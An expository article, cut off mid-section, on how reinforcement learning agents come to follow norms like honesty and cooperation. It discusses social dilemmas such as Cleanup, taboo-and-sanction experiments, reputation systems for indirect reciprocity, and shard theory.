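# How reinforcement learning agents acquire norms such as honesty and cooperation

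## What it means for a learning agent to follow a norm

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The training procedure adjusts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, learned partly this way.

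A norm is a standard of behaviour that a group upholds among its members, such as waiting your turn, paying your share or not lying. It is not obvious whether a reinforcement learning agent can acquire such standards, because its reward is only a number, and neither the reward nor the agent's observations need be labelled "honest" or "cooperative". An agent might still end up behaving honestly. Whether it would then be following a norm or only appearing to depends on what "following" means, and people use the word in several quite different senses.

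### Rewards, policies and shared worlds

A learning agent learns a policy, a mapping from what it has observed to what it does. Usually a neural network stores this mapping, and the agent learns through many small changes to the network's parameters. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained agents that observed coloured pixels and chose small movements. No single movement means anything by itself, but enough of them in the right order may help the group.

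Training does not push the agent towards the largest reward on offer at the moment. It pushes the policy towards a high total over time, in which later rewards count for less:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i^t\right]$$

Agent *i*'s expected return is the sum of the rewards *r* it receives at each step *t*, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay, averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the agents' choices. Hughes and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now. This definition matters for norms because their benefits often come late and go mostly to others.

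The usual formal model for several agents acting in one world is the Markov game, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still calls the standard framework. At each step, every agent gets its own, often partial, observation of the world's state and picks an action. The agents' combined actions, plus some chance, determine the next state, and each agent then receives its own reward. The designer attaches rewards to physical events, such as eating an apple, and does not need to define cooperation anywhere in the program.

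### Social dilemmas

Because each agent has its own reward, what is good for one can be bad for the others. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). In each cell, the left-hand number is the row player's payoff and the right-hand number is the column player's.

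| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way, the row player gains one point by defecting. The column player has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists call the two motives for defecting greed (getting 4 rather than 3) and fear (getting 1 rather than 0).

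In the table, cooperation is a single action that a player either takes or doesn't. Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees, and belongs to whole policies rather than single actions. In Gathering, one of their games, two agents collect apples, and each can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. The researchers classified policies as cooperative or defecting by how often the agent fired. This classification was not part of the agents' rewards, which came from apples, and firing the beam earned nothing in itself.

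Researchers often study this with a game called Cleanup, or Clean Up. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which five agents earn one point for every apple they collect. Waste steadily builds up in a body of water some distance from the orchard. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples regrow, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each round starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent removes some of the waste. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games, has a seven-player version in which the cleaning tool works only at short range, so an agent must leave the orchard to clean. An agent does best by staying among the apples while enough others clean, but if every agent stays there, none of them gets anything. The baseline agents in the 2018 paper, which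 learned only from the apples they collected themselves, failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

The same 2018 paper also uses a game called Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and a bare patch never recovers. Cooperating in Harvest means leaving fruit on the trees, while in Cleanup it means cleaning the river and in Gathering it means not shooting the other player. An observer who saw only the pixels and button presses would struggle to recognize all three as cooperation.

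### Norms as patterns of sanctions

Human groups often use norms to manage such dilemmas. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines norms by expectations, so that people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. A definition based on sanctions is more useful for learning agents, because agents can observe sanctions. A sanction is an act by which one agent shows approval or disapproval of another's behaviour, such as a frown, a compliment, a fine or a prison sentence. A social norm is then a standard of behaviour that a group upholds through a shared pattern of sanctions.

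*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which the pattern must be conventional, meaning that people reproduce it because of precedent. It must also hold among strangers as well as among friends or family, so a household's private rule about birthdays would not qualify.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, use car horns to illustrate social norms. Drivers dislike being honked at, mostly because every driver knows that a honk can be a rebuke. Whenever one driver is within earshot of another, they have an opportunity to sanction. A rebuking honk expresses disapproval, and in the paper's formal model silence counts as approval. Some honks only warn of danger, so the signal is noisy, but the overall pattern of honks and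 silences still shapes how people drive, whether or not anyone has written the rule down.

On this definition, a norm is a fact about the group, and it need not be sensible. Leibo and colleagues mention eating with the right hand and wearing black at funerals, customs that could easily have been different. An agent that lives alone can be gentle without following any social norm, because there is no group to uphold one with sanctions.

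Norms differ a lot in how easy they are to recognise. "Do not eat the red berry" is concrete because every breach involves a red berry, so an agent that can tell red from green has most of what it needs to recognise one. Researchers can also build such cues into the environment. In one of the games of Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey once it eats, so grey agents are mostly the idle ones. The researchers compare this to a child with chocolate still on its face, which reveals the theft of a cookie even to someone who didn't see it.

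"Do not deceive" is an abstract norm because the acts it forbids have no shape, sound or colour in common. A seller winds back an odometer, a guest praises a dinner he hated, and a witness says only true things but leaves out the one that matters. In each case, one party leads another to believe something false, where the other had a right to rely on them. Without that right there is no offence, so nobody objects when a footballer leans left and runs right to fool an opponent. The same words can also be honest at one time and deceptive at another, as when "The river is clean" is an honest report on Monday and a lie on Tuesday. Cooperation is abstract in the same way, as the three apple games show.

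### Four things an agent might do

Suppose an agent sells apples and must tell buyers which ones are bruised. Saying that it follows the norm of honesty might mean only that it behaves as the norm requires, in that its reports are true. This is a weak standard, because an agent that always prints "bruised" would meet it if every apple happened to be bruised.

Following a norm might mean responding to what the norm is about. Honesty concerns what other people come to believe, so an agent that is honest in this sense would change its behaviour when those beliefs change. For example, an agent selling a product would speak up if a buyer misread an accurate label. An experimenter can test for this by changing only the fact the norm concerns and observing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

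A stronger reading requires the agent to represent the norm, which means having an internal state that tracks whether behaviour meets the norm and using that state to choose its actions. A large enough set of separate habits could produce the right response in every case anyone thought to test, without any state that stood for "this would mislead her". Tracking alone is not enough either. As a comparison, Vinitsky and colleagues ran agents that learned to predict the group's disapproval but whose predictions had no influence on the game. Those agents tracked the norm accurately but did not use that information to choose their actions, so by this definition they did not represent the norm.

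Finally, the agent might be able to state the norm in words. A norm is explicit if someone can state it as a rule, and implicit if it guides behaviour but the agent cannot state it exactly. People rely largely on implicit norms. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how far apart people stand when they talk. Almost everyone in a culture keeps the usual distance and notices when a stranger doesn't, but almost nobody could write down the rule. They also cite studies in which children of two or three, too young to be expected to write out a rule, already react against people who break norms. Conversely, people can state rules that they go on to break.

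### Sellars on rules the learner does not grasp

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars addressed a version of this problem in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). He asked how anyone could learn a language if speaking one means obeying its rules. A rule is itself a sentence, so to obey it, in the full sense of doing something because the rule requires it, the learner must understand that sentence. Understanding it takes a language, which has its own rules that the learner must obey, and so on without end.

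Sellars thought it wasn't enough to say that a learner conforms to a rule, meaning only that its behaviour fits the rule. Behaviour can fit a rule by coincidence, and that isn't what happens when a child learns to speak English.

Sellars allowed that behaviour can exist because of a pattern that the learner does not grasp. His example was the dance by which a returning bee directs the hive to food. The bee has no plan of the dance and does not intend to perform it, yet each turn and wiggle occurs because it belongs to a dance that helped earlier bees survive and breed. Twenty years later Sellars put the idea in terms of training. Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule* quotes him as saying of such behaviour that "the propensity to emit behavior of the pattern has been selectively reinforced".

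In reinforcement learning, a rule can properly explain what a trained agent does even if the agent is unaware of it, because the designer, or the other agents who impose sanctions, may be the ones who know the rule. This answers one simple argument against learning norms from reward, which is that an agent must understand a norm before it can begin to follow it.

But Sellars's account doesn't identify which pattern a given course of training has reinforced. A finite history of rewards fits many rules. If waste was visible every time the agent was rewarded for cleaning, then "clean when you see waste" and "do your share" fit the history equally well, even if the designer had the second rule in mind.

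### Three agents at a river

Suppose three agents share a river and an orchard, as in Cleanup. The waste is brown and easy to see. A gauge on the bank also shows how dirty the water is, and during training it always agrees with the colour. The agents take turns cleaning, as both the human and artificial groups did to solve the problem in the 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues. If an agent idles on its turn, the others zap it.

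The *habit agent* cleans because visible waste triggers cleaning. The *forecasting agent* cleans when it predicts that idling would bring disapproval and a zap. The *sentence agent* holds the words "do your share" and consults them before it acts. All three clean equally well and on time, and their training logs would look the same.

Then, in autumn, harmless brown leaves cover the water. The factory upstream changes its process, so the real waste is now colourless and can be detected only with the gauge. Fog settles on the bank, and no agent can see who is working.

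The habit agent rakes leaves. The forecasting agent expects no zap in the fog, so it goes off to pick apples. The sentence agent reads the gauge and cleans the water, provided that it takes "your share" to mean a share of keeping the orchard alive. The phrase could also mean a share of the raking or of the apples. The agent must also let the sentence decide its action, since it could hold the sentence without acting on it.

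The story somewhat understates what a forecasting agent can do, because its designer could have built it to predict either whether the others will zap it or whether its behaviour is of a kind they zap. The two predictions agree in clear weather, where the agent trained, but differ in the fog. An agent that acts on the second prediction would stay at the river, if the group still condemns idling. Some changes would also favour forecasting. Suppose the group learns that cleaning stirs up poison from the riverbed and starts to zap anyone who cleans. The forecasting agent soon stops cleaning. The habit agent continues until enough zaps have worn the habit away, and the sentence agent may continue even longer, still counting cleaning as doing its share.

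Hughes and colleagues had groups of five people play Clean Up, a game that involves cleaning a river, with players either identifiable or anonymous. Groups succeeded when players could track who had cleaned, and failed when everyone was anonymous. Artificial agents with an added reward for maintaining a good reputation showed the same difference. The researchers also argue that anonymity would very probably not have affected earlier cooperative agents, whose built-in motives don't depend on telling individuals apart. They infer this from how those agents work. If they are right, two groups of agents could clean the river equally well when identifiable but behave differently when anonymous. Any test that distinguishes a concept from a habit likewise needs a situation in which agents that otherwise behave alike would act differently.

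There are three competing views of what an agent needs in order to acquire a norm such as honesty or cooperation. The first is that reward and punishment are enough, so that agents whose acts have the right consequences in a rich enough environment will come to behave as the norm requires without any separate understanding of it. The second is that the agent needs an internal model of the norm, such as a learned predictor of what its group disapproves of, to consult when it acts and when it judges others. The third is that the agent gets the concept from language. On this view, an agent trained on human text already has concepts such as "honest" and "fair share", and can act by working out what someone like itself does in a situation like this, as the theory of appropriateness proposes.

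## The case that reward and punishment are enough

On the simplest of these views, an agent only needs to live among others who punish violations of a norm by more than the agent gains from them. It then learns to comply through ordinary reinforcement learning, much as it learns to go around a wall. If punishing violators is also rewarded, agents learn to do that too, and the group ends up with both compliance and enforcement. People who hold this view think the agent has nothing further to acquire.

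A rough inequality shows what the view depends on. Suppose that a breach gains the agent *g*, and that with probability *p* a sanction costing it *s* follows *d* steps later. Complying then pays better than breaching when

$$\gamma^{d} \, p \, s > g$$

where γ is the discount factor. No term here stands for what the breach is or why the group objects to it. If the view is right, that is its great attraction, because one learning procedure would serve for queueing, cleaning a river and telling the truth.

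Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) took this position explicitly in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. They assumed nothing about whether their agents could understand the concept of a rule. In their model, compliance just means avoiding whatever the group's scheme classes as punishable. The same team published the full version of the experiment in 2022.

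### A world with a poisonous berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained populations of twelve agents, each with its own neural network, and placed eight at a time in a small two-dimensional world. The agents see only the pixels around them, and can move, turn and fire a beam at each other. Berries of 24 colours grow there, each worth 4 points, and are so plentiful that agents hardly compete for them. The pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, any berry it eats is worth only 1 point, and neither it nor the other agents can see that it is poisoned.

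The researchers compared three versions of this world. The first has no taboos. In the second, the pink berry is taboo, so an agent that eats one changes colour to the other agents, though it cannot see the change itself. The third keeps that taboo and adds one on a harmless berry, and eating either berry produces the same mark.

The shooter loses 20 points for firing the beam at someone, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the shooter also gains the 35 points the target loses, and the mark then disappears.

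| Target of the beam | Shooter | Target | Group as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

Punishing an offender rewards the punisher but always lowers the group's total reward at that moment. A taboo can make up for this loss only by keeping agents away from the poison.

The taboo on pink berries also differs from the norms in Cleanup or Harvest because it involves no conflict of interest. An agent benefits from avoiding the poison, but finding out which berry to avoid is hard. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether sanctions can teach something that individual experience can't.

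### Why a quick punishment teaches more than a slow illness

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later loss. Part of the problem is that discounting shrinks later losses. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 10 points that arrives 100 steps after an action counts as only 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.7 points, when the agent acts, while an immediate punishment of 10 points counts as the full 10.

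The penalties in the berry world make the gap much wider. Poison takes 3 points off each later berry, a loss discounted to at most 1.1 points when the agent is deciding whether to eat the pink one. If a neighbour zaps the agent ten steps after it eats (the ten is an illustrative guess), the 35-point penalty is discounted to nearly 32. The agent would have to eat almost thirty berries while poisoned before the illness counted for as much as the zap.

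Discounting matters less, though, than the difficulty of identifying what caused a loss. A loss with a discounted value of 3.7 would still deter an agent that knew its cause. But in a hundred steps an agent eats many other berries and bumps into several neighbours, and any of these events could have caused the loss. Training made this harder because the networks learned from stretches of 100 steps at a time, so a pink berry and the losses it caused would rarely fall within the same stretch. Otherwise, the network could link the harm to the berry only through its own running estimate of future reward. When a zap comes a few steps after the agent eats the berry, far fewer events could have caused it.

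### What the agents learned

Without taboos, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, and the share of time they spent poisoned didn't fall during training. In both versions with taboos, that share soon dropped below the level in the groups without them. After the initial learning, the groups with taboos also earned more total reward, even counting the reward lost through punishment.

The agents first learned to stop zapping unmarked neighbours, which only loses points. Then they got much better at hitting marked ones. After that, they started to eat fewer taboo berries, and the number of successful punishments fell again as offenders became rarer. The agents could not learn to avoid taboo berries until others reliably punished them for eating them.

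Surprisingly, the groups with the pointless taboo did best of all in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the two taboo conditions, with 15 populations in each. Group returns were significantly higher with the extra taboo only in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the differences in the fourth and fifth remain significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

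The researchers attribute this to practice. An agent must learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately, but chasing an offender and aiming the beam take the same skill whichever berry the offender ate. With two taboo berries, there are more offenders early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. They punish more quickly and reliably, which makes both taboos easier to learn, including the one that matters. Late in training, the groups with two taboo berries ate fewer taboo berries in total than the groups with one.

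To test this, the team checked whether populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less of the second fifth poisoned. With only the useful taboo, the correlation was strong (r = −0.79, p = 0.0004). With the pointless taboo added, it was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). The researchers then tested agents outside training, placing each one alone in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent for up to 30 steps. Agents that were eager to punish early on again tended to avoid the poison later, and the correlation was again clear with one taboo (r = −0.86) but not significant with two (r = −0.46, p = 0.085). All the populations with two taboos punished a lot early on and ate little poison later, and this lack of variation makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the statistical support for the practice explanation is weakest in the two-taboo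 condition, which is the one it is meant to explain. The comparison between conditions is better evidence for it, because agents with the extra taboo were quicker both to punish a marked agent and to avoid the pink berry.

In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues also tested when adding a pointless taboo helps. They varied the number of players from 6 to 10, the number of berry types from 16 to 28 and the delay of the poison from 50 to 150 steps. All three changed how much the extra taboo helped. The benefit tended to be larger in more crowded worlds and where the poison was harder to trace, though it didn't rise steadily with any of the three variables. They also noticed that some populations with only the useful taboo went back to zapping innocent neighbours after learning not to, while none of the populations with both taboos did.

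An agent that hasn't worked out that one berry is poisonous can't tell the useful taboo from the pointless one, because eating either berry leads to a zap. People, too, often follow norms without knowing whether the norms protect them. In an example from the 2020 paper, Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal. The cooks generally can't explain the practice except as their tradition.

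### The taboo and the bounty came from the designers

The designers, not the agents, chose which berry to forbid, made offenders change colour, and rewarded agents for punishing them. Köster and colleagues acknowledge this and call the reward "hefty". A sceptic can reply that the experiment only shows agents doing what they are rewarded for, which nobody had doubted.

The natural defence is that human children also meet norms already in force. Adults wear black at funerals, for example, and react when someone doesn't. A child learns to comply and eventually to react in the same way, without having to work out the rule from first principles. There is also human precedent for a rule that comes from one source and is enforced by everyone. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker could declare an act unlawful, but there were no public enforcers. Citizens had to shun an outlaw and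 could take his property, or even his life, without repercussions.

People also seem to learn how to punish from their society. Rules about how to respond to a breach vary substantially between societies, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* takes this as a sign that individuals can learn them. So the defence applies to much of what the designers supplied. An experiment on how a newcomer learns a norm can reasonably start with the norm in place, just as a study of how children learn French can take the language as given.

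The bounty in the berry world is harder to match to anything in human life. Nobody gives a child 15 points for telling off a queue-jumper, and telling people off can be unpleasant and risky, so something else must encourage people to do it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offers a very simple candidate in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Behaviour that a group approves of is usually also common, and people and other animals like what is familiar. Unexpected events are arousing in a way that tends to be unpleasant. Observers therefore feel good when they see a familiar act and are friendlier to whoever did it, while an odd act makes them feel bad and act less friendly. Much early enforcement might require only these reactions.

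If Heyes is right, ordinary learning could supply the motive to punish as well as the skill. But individuals who learned to punish this way would punish a harmless novelty as readily as a theft, and critics have asked whether this amounts to normativity at all. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, gives the example of fruit flies. A female fly that watches other females choose males of one colour comes to prefer that colour, and the preference can spread into a local tradition. If conforming through social learning is enough, the flies have norms too. The berry agents have a stronger claim to norms than the flies because they also punish one another, but they do so because their designers reward them for it.

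Köster and colleagues mention another possible source for the bounty, a mild tendency to punish whatever others punish, backed by disapproval of those who fail to join in. An agent with this tendency needs to know what others disapprove of, and it could learn this through a predictor of disapproval like the one Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents. But the agent would then have a model of the norm, or something close to it, which begins to weaken the claim that reward and punishment are enough.

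### Sanctions that pay for themselves

Punishers don't need a bounty if the sanction saves them money, as it does when they refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. When people help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, a stranger who has only heard about a helpful act can reward it. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity.

The usual model is the donation game, in which a player can pay a cost *c* to give another player a larger benefit *b*. In a single anonymous meeting, keeping the money is always better. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when reinforcement learners that have come to cooperate will go on doing so. In the simplest reputation system, called image scoring, giving earns a good name and refusing earns a bad one. Suppose that players refuse anyone they know to be bad, and that each player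 sees a partner's reputation with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good. Giving to players in good standing is then stable if and only if

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

A player who refuses today saves *c*. At the next meeting, the partner sees the player's bad reputation with probability *q* and withholds *b*, so the expected discounted loss is γ*qb*. Refusing is a mistake when γ*qb* is larger than *c*. This is the earlier inequality, with a lost favour as the sanction and a delay of one step. If *b* is five times *c* and γ is 0.99, refusing is a mistake once partners see reputations more than about a fifth of the time.

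Yet agents can satisfy this sort of condition and still fail to learn to cooperate. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained ten agents with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Reputations were always visible, and the discount factor γ was 0.99. A central authority assigned reputations by Stern Judging, a rule under which it is good to help the good and to refuse the bad. In theory, cooperation is stable under these conditions, but the agents reached only about 40% cooperation even when the benefit was ten times the cost. At five times the cost, Stern Judging did hardly any better than an ineffective rule, although models in which agents copy their successful neighbours predict around 70% cooperation.

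Universal refusal is also stable. While most agents ignore reputations, a good one brings no benefit, so no agent learns to seek one, and reputations stay worthless. Anastassacos and colleagues overcame this by adding some agents with fixed strategies to the population and by giving each agent a bonus for how well its strategy would do against itself, as it would have to if everyone used it. Their use of the bonus implies that the sanctions alone weren't enough for these learners.

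Later work is more encouraging. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) reports high cooperation under Stern Judging among 50 independent Q-learners, with a benefit ten times the cost. However, the model supplies the link between giving and being helped that earlier agents had struggled to find, because an agent that receives help credits the benefit to the last action it took in the same kind of situation. The study also shows that agents can learn a norm whether or not it is fair. When the model applied Stern Judging to dealings within a group and image scoring to dealings between groups, populations often learned a form of cooperation that benefited only the majority.

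*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners under several rules for assigning reputations. Each rule determines the reputation a player gets for helping or refusing a partner in good or bad standing.

| Rule | Helps the good | Refuses the good | Helps the bad | Refuses the bad | Where the 500 learners ended up |
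|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | cooperation |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | mutual refusal |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | mutual refusal |

The two rules that work both let a player refuse a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Under image scoring, a player that punishes a cheat looks like a cheat itself. Geng and colleagues still found stable cooperation under image scoring because their agents always refused bad partners and only had to learn how to treat good ones.

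Chiva Gil also found a tipping point. Once enough agents discriminate by reputation instead of always refusing, the whole population quickly switches to cooperation. Whether it reaches that point depends heavily on details of the learning algorithm, and noisier updates help. Geng and colleagues similarly found in simulations that agents that learn from smaller samples of experience have noisier estimates, which can move them out of mutual refusal. But they also found that even in a one-shot donation game with no reputations, agents that start out optimistic and explore too little can get stuck cooperating, although refusing would earn them a higher reward. With a benefit four times the cost, this can happen whenever they explore less than half the time. A researcher who saw only the behaviour might conclude that the agents had acquired a norm, when they had just failed to learn that refusing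 was the better option.

### Tracing a favour through other people's opinions

Reputation also poses a credit assignment problem, and a harder one than the berry example. An agent gives to a stranger, the stranger tells others, the others revise their opinion of the agent, and some of them later decide whether to give to it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single learner could fit into an established population that judges by versions of Stern Judging or Simple Standing. Several standard methods failed whenever the best policy depended on the partner's reputation, settling instead on a constant policy such as always giving or never giving.

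The researchers' own method reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation, with no bonus for good behaviour. The learner watches the others and estimates how each one assigns reputations and responds to them. It can then calculate how a slightly larger gift now would change its reputation, and so what it will receive later. This supports the case for reward, since the agent pursues only its own points. It fits less well with the view that no internal model is needed, because the method that worked gives the agent a model of how its neighbours judge, and the methods without one failed.

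All these agents faced a rule for judging behaviour that somebody else had written. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the rule emerges as well. Each of the ten agents keeps a number between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at zero, and nothing in the program makes a high number good. The agents exchange these opinions with their neighbours in a network, meet in random pairs, and learn both how to rate others and how to act on the ratings. Cooperation and a shared way of rating appeared together. This answers much of the complaint about designers, though not all of it. The paper describes the learning as driven entirely by rewards from the environment, but the training objective also contains a term that pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours'. This term builds in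 a preference for agreement, like the conformist tendency that might replace the bounty in the berry world.

Rewards may not be the only way agents come to cooperate. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) attributes the effect of reputation in its model to a change in how agents use social information when they learn, rather than to any direct incentive to cooperate. If that holds more widely, a good reputation matters partly because other agents learn from those who have one.

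### Whether an evaluating mind could value justice

The philosopher Julia Haas gives a reason to think that the same mechanism could extend from berries and donations to justice. In "Moral Gridworlds" (2020) she proposed a way of modelling artificial moral cognition, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* sets out the view of the mind behind her work. Haas argues that besides reasoning and feeling, minds constantly assign value, even in selecting where to look. People often overlook this third activity, so a machine that reasons but doesn't feel seems to them unfit for morality. Minds can assign value to concrete things, such as food or fire, and to abstract ones, such as equality or justice. If telling just from unjust rests on assigning value, then reinforcement learning, which already works with rewards and values, is a sensible place to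 look for artificial moral cognition. Peter Railton's "Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial" also compares human and machine learners.

One objection is that an agent which avoids a taboo only because of the zaps doesn't hold the norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes following a norm for instrumental reasons, such as fear of punishment, from endorsing it, which means finding compliance rewarding in itself. The paper suggests measuring the difference by how far compliance depends on outside rewards. The berry agents still avoided the taboo berries, including the harmless one, when they were alone in the empty room with nobody to punish them. But the researchers had switched learning off for these tests, so the agents could not discover that the punishers had gone. The agents also see only part of their usual world, so an empty view there doesn't mean that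 nobody is near. An ingrained habit would look the same as endorsement in these tests. Human motives are probably mixed too, as the same paper allows, so a defender of the view can reply that people rarely meet the ideal of pure endorsement either.

A harder problem for Haas's argument is that a mind can only value justice if it can tell when something is just. Köster and colleagues stress that their berry agents began without any representation of norms, violations or punishment, and learned whatever internal features helped them earn points. A feature that responds to pink is enough to detect a pink berry, but to detect a lie, an agent would have to learn from reward a feature that responds to the gap between what the speaker knows and what the listener comes to believe. In most training histories, a simpler cue, such as the look on the listener's face, would predict the punishment nearly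 as well.

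## The case that the agent needs a model of the norm

Reward can shape habits that fit a norm as long as the agent's surroundings stay the same. On the second view, habits can't do more than that, so an agent needs an internal model of the norm to follow it flexibly.

The forecasting agent at the river has a model of the norm, so it adapts sooner than the habit agent when the group starts to zap cleaners. It can revise the model after seeing someone zap a neighbour, before it gets zapped itself. It can also use the model to decide whom to zap, which a habit of cleaning doesn't help it do.

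### Whether a network can respond to what it does not represent

One argument for this view comes from shard theory, a research programme about how training by reward shapes what neural networks value, including brains. *Shard Theory*, an overview from 2022, gives the example of a baby. When a lollipop happens to touch the baby's tongue, simple inborn circuits strengthen whatever computations were running just before. After enough lollipops, the child has a circuit that makes it reach for any bright red disc in view. This circuit is a shard, meaning a part of the network that steers behaviour when certain situations activate it.

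A shard needs a detector for whatever activates it. The overview concludes that no shard can be sensitive to a concept "you don't represent anywhere in your neural net". By this argument, reward cannot build an aversion to deceiving if nothing in the network differs between when the agent deceives and when it doesn't, because reward would have nothing to strengthen.

The overview uses "represent" to mean only feature detection, and in that sense the claim is close to true by definition. If a network's output depends on whether a statement is a lie, something between the input and the output must depend on it too. A smoke alarm represents smoke in the same sense. It doesn't follow that the network has one state that stands for deception, or that it uses the same state when it speaks and when it listens. The overview allows that shards may share detectors or have separate ones, so an agent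 could have one detector for false reports about apples and another, unconnected one for false reports about rivers. Such an agent would be consistent with the argument without having any state that tracks honesty in general.

Someone who thinks reward is enough could therefore accept the argument and reply that reward also builds the detectors. The agents in the berry taboo experiment did develop a response to pink. But this may not work for harder concepts. According to the overview, reward arrives too rarely to train a capable network from scratch in a complex world, so a highly intelligent learner must also learn by predicting what it will observe. Reward also strengthens every cue that the network can already detect and that brings a little more reward, such as the look on a listener's face.

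In the comments on the overview, one reader asked how anyone could wire a simple inborn circuit to recognise deception. Another replied that deception may not be a natural category for such circuits, and that cooperating with anything that looks like an agent may be a better one. Nobody offered evidence, and the overview itself reports no experiments and rates the theory's chances of working out as poor. Where the detector comes from remains an open question, and one answer is to train it separately, by prediction.

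### A classifier that learns from public sanctions

Vinitsky and colleagues built such a learner, which they call the Classifier Norm Model. Each agent has a policy network that learns from reward and a separate network, the classifier, that learns to predict what the group will punish. In the berry taboo experiment, the designers decided who counted as an offender, whereas here an act counts as an offence only if the group has tended to punish acts like it.

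The agents learn from a public record of sanctions. When one agent has another within range of its beam, zapping counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Each entry records who could have zapped whom, what the potential punisher saw just beforehand, and whether it fired. Every agent receives every entry, including those from parts of the world it never visits. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars from rival companies might share. The agents' rewards and policies stay private, so a company would not have to reveal how its cars work, and human drivers could take part by honking.

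The classifier takes in a single image, the potential punisher's view, and outputs a number Ψ between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the group is to disapprove. Training adjusts it to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(c,z)} \Big[ z\log\Psi(c) + (1-z)\log\big(1-\Psi(c)\big) \Big]$$

Here *c* is the view, *z* is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't, and *M* is the number of opportunities. Only one of the two terms counts for each opportunity. If the agent fired, a classifier output of 0.9 gives a loss of −log 0.9, or about 0.1. An output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, because the loss grows as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

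When zaps are rare, a classifier can get a low loss by always predicting that nobody will fire. To prevent this, the researchers randomly sampled 32 zaps and 1,024 held shots from each batch, averaged the loss separately for zaps and held shots, and weighted the two averages equally. With this weighting, an output above 0.5 means that the group zaps the behaviour in view more often than it zaps behaviour in general, so the classifier can label an act an offence even if the group rarely zaps it.

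The classifier affects behaviour through an extra reward for punishing. When an agent fires at another, it gets a bonus α if its classifier's output is at least 0.5, and pays a penalty β if the output is lower. Holding fire brings neither. In most of the experiments, the penalty was twice the bonus, so the extra reward favours firing only if more than two thirds of the shots hit agents that the classifier condemns:

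$$p\,\alpha - (1-p)\,2\alpha > 0 \quad\text{when}\quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The agent doesn't have to guess which targets these are, because its policy network receives the classifier's verdict as an input.

The researchers froze the classifiers after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. After that, each agent kept updating its policy, but its standard for what counts as an offence no longer changed.

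### What the groups settled on

In the first of two games, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where berries can grow. The berries are red, green or blue, and an agent can replant any of them in another colour. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour ripens. The field's total yield is therefore roughly proportional to

$$r^2 + g^2 + b^2$$

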